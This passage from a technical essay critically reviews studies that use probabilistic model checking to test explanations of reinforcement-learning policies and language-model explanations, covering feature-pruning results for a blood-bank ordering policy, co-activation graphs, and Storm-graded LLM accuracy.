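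| x₁ (last day) | 0.020 to 0.029 | 0.0144 (+37%) |
| Weekday | 0.020 to 0.029 | about 0.0105 |
| Pending order | 0.029 | 0.0105 |

Removing the freshest-stock input raises the risk of running out more than removing any other input, but it slightly lowers the risk of a full store. Removing the oldest-stock input raises the risk of a full store the most and lowers the risk of running out. Removing x₃ also lowers the risk of a full store, by 7%. A claim that a policy relies on an input is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the event.

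Gross attributes the decreases to "minor decision noise" from those inputs. A simpler explanation may be that the policy learned to minimise a total penalty, not either of these two probabilities. An input can help the policy avoid waste while slightly raising the risk of an empty store, so removing that input would look like an improvement when only that risk is measured.

### Why the percentages mislead

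Removing x₅ increases the risk of running out by 1,048%, while removing x₁ increases the risk of filling the store by 37%. The first increase is about 28 times the second in relative terms, and the gap is even wider in absolute terms. Without x₅, the store runs out in 304 more runs out of 1,000, while without x₁ it fills up in only 4 more. The largest decrease in the risk of running out is 30%, which is a smaller relative change than the 37% increase but a larger absolute one, at 9 runs in 1,000.

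The percentage also depends on whether it measures the change in the probability of running out or of not running out. When x₅ is missing, the probability of getting through the 200 steps without an empty store falls from 0.971 to 0.667, a drop of 31%, while the risk of an empty store rises by 1,048%. If the optimal policy's risk rose by the same 0.304, the increase would be about 97 billion percent, and for an original risk of zero the percentage is undefined.

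The relative change also depends on the choice of 200 steps. Gross found that both risks grow steadily as the period gets longer. If they keep accumulating at the same rate, the probability of an empty store within a year is about 10% with all inputs and 77% without x₅, an increase of roughly 650%. Over unlimited time, both probabilities would approach 100% and the relative change would approach zero. Reporting the two probabilities and the period avoids these problems.

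### How hidden stock could empty the store

The large effect of x₅ is surprising at first. When the network receives x₅ = 0, its input understates the store's stock, so we would expect the network to order more and the store to run out less often.

The capacity limit may be part of the explanation. Suppose there are 20 units in the store on a Friday morning, 8 of them just delivered. The pruned network receives stock levels that add up to 12 and selects an order of 14. The store has room for only 10, so this order is unavailable. COOL-MC's alphabetical rule then replaces it, almost certainly with an order of zero. The 20 units have to last until Tuesday, and the probability that the store is empty by Monday morning is at least 1.4%. If this situation arose every Friday, the risk over 14 weekends would be at least 18%. The study doesn't report how often such substitutions occurred, so their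 contribution to the 33% is unknown.

The stock levels also reveal what day it is. Nobody orders on weekends, so after the first week some levels are always zero on certain days. Each entry in this table is the day on which the policy ordered the units:

| Morning | x₅ | x₄ | x₃ | x₂ | x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | none | none | Friday | Thursday | Wednesday |
| Tuesday | Monday | none | none | Friday | Thursday |
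| Wednesday | Tuesday | Monday | none | none | Friday |
| Thursday | Wednesday | Tuesday | Monday | none | none |
| Friday | Thursday | Wednesday | Tuesday | Monday | none |

If the policy orders every weekday, x₄ and x₅ are both zero on Monday, only x₄ is zero on Tuesday, and neither is zero from Wednesday to Friday. Removing these two inputs therefore hides some information about the weekday as well as the stock. The weak effect of removing the weekday also doesn't show that the weekday is unimportant for ordering, because the policy may be getting the same information from the stock, like the robot with two identical distance sensors.

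Research on simple rules suggests that both kinds of information are useful. *Blood platelet production: a novel approach for practical optimization* presents a nearly optimal rule with a fixed target level for each day of the week. *Blood platelet production: Optimization by dynamic programming and simulation* presents another, with one target for young platelets and one for the total stock. The trained policy's dependence on x₄ and x₅ therefore makes sense, even if the size of the effect is partly an artefact.

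The oldest stock, x₁, affects the risk of a full store only indirectly. The store can't be full tomorrow if any unit expires unused today, and on a day without demand every unit in x₁ expires. So x₁ must already be zero in any state from which the store can fill up overnight. Assuming the network receives plain counts, setting the weights for x₁ to zero changes nothing in those states, and the last order before a full store is the same with or without this input. The 37% increase must come from earlier orders that bring the store into those states more often. Gross's explanation, that the policy uses information about old stock to avoid overstocking, can apply only to those earlier orders.

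### An order that is never pending

Removing the pending order does not change either risk. Gross suggests that the policy has learned to infer what it needs from the stock, but there is a more basic explanation in the model.

The policy orders in the decision phase, and the order is pending only during the demand phase that follows. By the next decision it has arrived and become x₅. What the pending-order feature contains at that point depends on a detail that Gross's description leaves open:

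- If the model resets the feature after delivery, it is zero at every decision. Its weights are then always multiplied by zero, and removing them can't change a decision of any network, trained or untrained.
- If the model doesn't reset it, the feature still holds yesterday's order, which is the same number as x₅. It adds no information, but a network could still use it, and removing it could change some decisions.

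An effect of exactly zero on both risks fits the first case better. The second would require a network to depend heavily on one copy of a number and not at all on the other. The result doesn't show that the policy learned to infer anything in either case, because x₅ already contains all the information in a pending order.

The original model, in *Blood Platelet Inventory Management* (Haijema, van Dijk and van der Wal, 2017), describes the state by only the weekday and the stock of each age. Gross added the pending order and the phase flag because his version splits each day into two steps. The flag is also the same at every decision, so removing it would be just as uninformative. The *MC PIA* documentation recommends hiding variables from the policy that only the model's structure requires.

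### Importance where there is nothing to decide

Gross also labelled each state with the feature that ranks first in permutation importance, as in the sepsis study, and computed the expected number of steps until each label first appears. This number is 0 for x₁, 3.02 for the weekday, about 9.5 for the pending order, about 10.7 for x₅ and 20.85 for x₃.

These times show when a feature first ranks highest, not how much it matters. The 0 for x₁ means only that x₁ ranks first in the start state. The freshest stock, which has by far the largest effect on the risk of running out, takes more than ten steps to rank first.

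The pending order ranks first, on average, within the first five days, even though removing it changes neither risk. This is probably because the labels also cover the demand phase. COOL-MC's algorithm, as Gross presents it, queries the policy and attaches labels in every state it visits. In the demand phase, the pending order is often above zero, and changing it can change the network's output. But the output has no effect there because the model has only one available action.

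If a run begins with a decision, all odd-numbered steps are demand phases, when there is nothing to decide. The weekday's average of 3.02 would fit a label that nearly always first appears at step 3, although other combinations could produce the same average.

Shuffling can cause the same problem in the decision phase, because it may give a decision state a pending order taken from a demand state. If the feature is reset, that combination never occurs in the model. Both problems would disappear if the tool shuffled values only among weekday decisions and labelled only those states.

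The labels matter for queries too. Gross proposes P=?(◇ (friday ∧ ¬imp_d)) to detect whether the policy ignores the weekday on Friday, when it has to order for the weekend. But a Friday demand state can satisfy this formula even if the weekday ranked first for the actual order. The formula can also be satisfied when the weekday ranks second, which doesn't mean the policy ignores it.

### Ordering 6 units instead of 14

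Gross's last test changes an action instead of an input. He made the policy order 6 units wherever it had ordered 14, then rebuilt the chain. This change affects 11.8% of the states, or roughly a quarter of those in which the policy makes a decision. The probability of an empty store fell from 0.029 to 0.0287, and that of a full store from 0.0105 to 0.0103.

Removing an input can change any decision, and the result depends on how the network responds to a zero in its place. Replacing an action tests the consequences of one particular choice without changing the network or its inputs. For example, if the robot near the edge goes carefully wherever it would have gone fast, its probability of falling drops from 0.0244 to 0.0110. This result is the same for every network that makes the robot's original decisions, whereas removing an input made one such network safer and another more dangerous.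 However, replacing an action doesn't show why the policy chose it.

The new action also has to be available. An order of 6 fits wherever an order of 14 does. If the test replaced 6 with 14 instead, some orders would exceed the capacity, and the alphabetical rule would probably turn them into orders of zero.

Gross concludes that the policy orders 14 units when the store has enough stock to absorb a smaller order. The small effect could also have other causes. The 11.8% is a share of states, not visits, and some states are extremely rare. For example, the policy takes about 400 million steps on average, or more than half a million years, to first order 19 units. The policy can also make up for a small order, because it receives the lower stock level the next day and may then order more. This could also explain why the risk of an empty store fell slightly although the bank ordered less.

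The definition of "empty" matters here as well. Reducing an order between Monday and Thursday can't make the store empty the next day, because an order of 6 units still arrives in the morning, but it can easily leave patients short. If Tuesday's order shrinks from 14 to 6, the bank has 8 fewer units on Wednesday, when average demand is 8. Storm could compute the expected unmet demand before and after the replacement, since the model already contains the formula as part of the training penalty. Repeating the test for Friday orders alone would show whether the large orders matter for the weekend.

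## Testing explanations of a policy against the checked model

Gross's explanation of why the blood-bank policy doesn't need the pending order sounded reasonable, but there was a simpler one based on the model's structure. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the network reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without being faithful.

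Atrey and colleagues tested a popular explanation of how trained networks play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The explanation is that the networks learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks, and a saliency map seemed to confirm this by showing that the network was very sensitive to the tunnel. When the team mirrored the bricks so that the tunnel was on the other side, the sensitivity did not follow it. They also collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps, and found more direct evidence for only three.

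A checked model makes some explanations easy to test. Suppose someone says the robot near the edge goes fast at distance 2 because this is the safest action there. The robot falls with probability 0.0220 if it goes fast once and is careful from then on, but with probability 0.0110 if it is careful from the start, so the explanation is false.

### Neurons that are active together

Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, used model checking to choose the states in which to examine a network. A co-activation graph has one node for each neuron, and the weight of a link is the correlation between two neurons' activations. The procedure has four steps:

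1. Build the policy's Markov chain for a PCTL property, such as P=1(◇ jobs = 2), which requires the taxi to finish two jobs with certainty. Check the property with Storm and collect the states that belong to it.
2. Pass each of these states to the network and record how active every neuron is.
3. Compute the correlation Wᵢⱼ between the activations of each pair of neurons i and j across the states.
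4. Rank the neurons with PageRank, an algorithm that originally ranked web pages.

PageRank repeats the following calculation until the scores settle:

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ · PR(j) / D(j)

N is the number of neurons, D(j) is the total weight of neuron j's links, and d is usually 0.85. A neuron gets a high score if it correlates strongly with other neurons that have high scores. The input features are nodes too, so the same scores rank the inputs.

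Gross and Spieker also split each graph into communities, which are groups of neurons linked more strongly to each other than to the rest. Modularity, which is at most 1, measures how clear the split is. For the taxi, they compared one job with two jobs, and critical with non-critical states. They call a state critical if the network's scores for its best and worst actions differ by at least 100.

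| States | Number | Highest-ranked inputs | Hidden layer of the top neuron | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job | 12 | Fuel, passenger's x destination, jobs done | 1 | 0.29 |
| Two jobs | 206 | Passenger's destination, jobs done | 3 | 0.25 |
| Two jobs, critical | 22 | Passenger's destination, passenger on board | 4 | 0.25 |
| Two jobs, non-critical | 184 | Passenger's destination, taxi's x position | 3 | 0.23 |

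The communities overlap by about 97% in the first comparison and 93% in the second, so largely the same parts of the network are involved. In both comparisons, the smaller set of states has slightly higher modularity, which may be due to its size. Two unrelated neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative, over 12 random states, but only 0.07 over 206.

The taxi example doesn't compare safe with unsafe behaviour, because the taxi finishes both jobs with certainty. For a cleaning robot, Gross and Spieker compared two kinds of failure, an empty battery (probability 0.6) and a wrong change of room (0.02). The inputs ranked in the same order for both, and the communities overlapped by 95%. Storm can compute the probability of an empty battery from every state, so one could directly compare states where this probability is high with states where it is low.

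### What the pruning test supports

Gross and Spieker tested the rankings for the taxi by pruning the highest-ranked inputs and checking the policy again. The probability of finishing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, and that of finishing one job fell from 1 to 0. The policy therefore needs at least some of these inputs. But they report no such test for low-ranked inputs, and pruning those might have lowered the probabilities just as much.

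The paper attributes the 0.25 to the taxi now picking one of four destinations at random. But the pruned policy is still deterministic, so it is more likely that the taxi always drives to the same destination, which is the right one for a quarter of the second passengers.

Another problem with the ranking for one job is that the destination never changes and the number of finished jobs stays at zero during the first job. A constant has no correlation with anything, so these two inputs can rank high only if some of the 12 states come from after the drop-off, when the job is already over.

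Correlation also can't distinguish an input that the network uses from one that changes along with it. For the robot with the thermometer, temperature and distance rise and fall together, so they have the same correlation with every neuron and get the same PageRank, even though the network ignores distance.

### Explanations in words

Language models can turn a table of numbers into a plain-language explanation. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, asked seven models to explain the decisions of a trained agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. People graded the explanations by hand and counted one as unsound if, for example, it described the left engine as correcting a tilt to the right, when that engine corrects a tilt to the left. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, large general-purpose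 models such as GPT-4o gave unsound explanations in 27% to 42% of cases, and two smaller models did so in more than 63%. The reasoning model o1-preview made no such errors.

In an earlier study, *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) used the model checker to test a language model's advice. They built the chain for the cleaning robot and extracted every state in which the policy's action could lead directly to a failure. For each state, they gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the environment, the state and the action, and it explained what had gone wrong and proposed a different action. They then put the proposed actions into the policy, rebuilt the chain and computed the probability of failure again. For comparison, they tried the policy's own second choice in each of these states.

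| Failure | Original policy | GPT-4 Turbo, description in words | GPT-4 Turbo, PRISM code | Policy's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty battery | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Wrong charging | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Wrong change of room | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Wrong idling | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

When given a description in words, the language model did better than the second choice only for the empty-battery failure. The two did equally well on the other three failures, so those results give no evidence that the language model's reasoning helped. The method changes only the last action before a failure, so it can't correct a robot that should have recharged much earlier.

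The new probabilities test only the proposed actions, and a good action can come with a bad explanation. Gross and Spieker therefore read the first 44 explanations for the empty battery themselves. They judged about three quarters correct, but acknowledge that this judgement may be subjective.

The wording of the description mattered. A description written for the battery problem lowered the probability of failure to 0.265, compared with 0.406 for the general one. When a language model is itself the policy, its observation is the text that describes the state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checked such policies but used the same text encoding throughout each task, so its results don't show how the encoding affects the probabilities.

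### Model checking as the answer key

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, replace the human grader with the model checker Storm. They ask the language model about the kinds of facts that explanations contain, rather than for a free-form explanation, and it answers in a fixed format that a program can grade.

For every state s, Storm computes V(s), the highest probability of success that any policy can achieve from there. It also computes Q(s, a), the probability of success if the agent first takes action a and then acts optimally, and D(s), the lowest possible probability of ending up in an unsafe state. These values settle ten types of question:

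| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is success from this state? | V(s) |
| Which action is best? Which is worst? | An action with the highest or lowest Q(s, a) |
| How do all the actions rank? | The order of their Q values, with ties in either order |
| Must every successful run pass through this state (a bottleneck)? | Yes, if success becomes impossible when runs end at this state |
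| Does this group of states contain a bottleneck? A dead end? | Yes, if one of them is a bottleneck, or has V(s) = 0 |
| Which of two states is more promising? Safer? A bottleneck? | The one with the higher V(s), with the lower D(s), or that is a bottleneck |

The seven environments were a slippery frozen lake, two classic puzzles (ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, and measuring water with jugs), a delivery task, a stock market, a job shop and a dam. For each type of question, Gross and Spieker gave the models up to 20 cases they expected to be hard, such as two states with nearly equal chances of success.

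Qwen3.5, a reasoning model, had an average accuracy of 0.85, and Gemma 4 31B had 0.70. The small Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43, below the 0.51 for random answers, and Gross and Spieker conclude that it commits to wrong answers rather than merely guessing.

The printed scores don't support that last conclusion well. In four environments, the random answers to "which state is more promising?" and "which state is safer?" are either all right or all wrong. With 20 independent questions, this would happen about once in 500,000 attempts, so each of these scores is probably based on one or very few questions. Excluding these scores, Gemma 3 1B averages 0.50 and random answers average 0.47. The two larger models still score much higher, at 0.83 and 0.72.

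Under the paper's rule, an estimated probability is correct only if it equals V(s), which a random number almost never does. If the error rates were simply shares of wrong answers, random answers would have an error rate near 1 on this question. Their error rates are between 0.45 and 0.75, so the scoring must give partial credit for close estimates.

### Where the language models go wrong

Gross and Spieker report which questions are hardest, but they don't sort the wrong answers by cause. Finding a dead end in a group of states has the lowest average score (0.59), followed by naming the worst action (0.60) and finding a bottleneck in a group (0.63). Picking the bottleneck from two states is the easiest (0.72). These averages include the random answers, so they understate how well the language models did on every question.

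On the hard cases, Gemma 3 1B scored exactly 0.50 on dead ends in all seven environments. Half the groups contain a dead end, so a model that always gives the same answer gets this score. The larger models also scored exactly 0.50 on dead ends in the job shop. A model that overlooks dead ends could describe a decision as a harmless delay when success is already impossible.

Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 and 0.98 on the two classic puzzles but only 0.59 on the job shop. It may have known the puzzles from its training data, but they are also easier because, as described, they involve no chance. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, by Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, tested the role of memory by removing the name of the lunar-landing environment from the prompt and reversing the order of the numbers that describe the state. Explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct but, by the study's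 measures, more concise and more helpful. DeepSeek-R1's explanations became more correct. GPT-5 graded all the explanations, including its own, against a baseline written by a person. One of the researchers reviewed the grades and found them mostly reliable, but they are weaker evidence than a computed answer.

### Consequences and reasons

A model checker can test claims about what an action leads to and which states an agent can still reach. The 2026 tests concern optimal behaviour, but Gross and Spieker note that the same method works for a particular policy. One such claim is that going fast at distance 1 would nearly double the robot's risk of falling. This is true, since from there the robot falls with probability 0.122 under the original policy and 0.238 under one that always goes fast.

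The robot with the thermometer is careful at distance 1 because the temperature reading is below 17 degrees. Its network responds only to the temperature, so it is false that the robot is careful *because* going fast would nearly double its risk. Storm would compute the same probabilities for both networks, because they make the same decisions.

Gross and Spieker argue that a language model must pass their tests before it can explain any policy faithfully, since every explanation consists of claims about the environment. The thermometer is a counterexample. "It was careful because the reading was below 17 degrees" is a faithful explanation, and giving it requires no knowledge of which action is best.

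Belouadah and colleagues graded reasons separately, by comparing the inputs named in each explanation with those that a gradient-based method had ranked highest. Like saliency, such a ranking only estimates what the network relied on. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which researchers can assess from observed behaviour, from mechanistic faithfulness, which they can assess only by intervening on the intermediate steps of the computation. Changing a policy's inputs and checking it again is also an intervention, but not on those steps.

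If the possible inputs are few enough to list, we can determine exactly which of them were enough to force the decision. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) define a set of inputs as sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever values the other inputs take, and as minimal if no smaller part of the set is also sufficient. At distance 1, the temperature alone is sufficient for the robot with the thermometer, and the distance is not, so this test rejects the false explanation.

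The paper applied the definition to a set of rules that allows or blocks the actions of AI agents, based on ten inputs with 124,416 possible combinations of values. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which could query the rules but not read them, found a minimal set of inputs in 58% of cases. Adding a one-sentence instruction to drop unnecessary inputs raised this to 75%. A simple algorithm that tries dropping each input in turn always finds a minimal set, using ten checks.

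The same algorithm would work for a trained taxi policy, whose inputs are small whole numbers. But the definition covers every combination of inputs, including ones that never occur in a run, so a minimal set could contain an input that makes no difference in any run.
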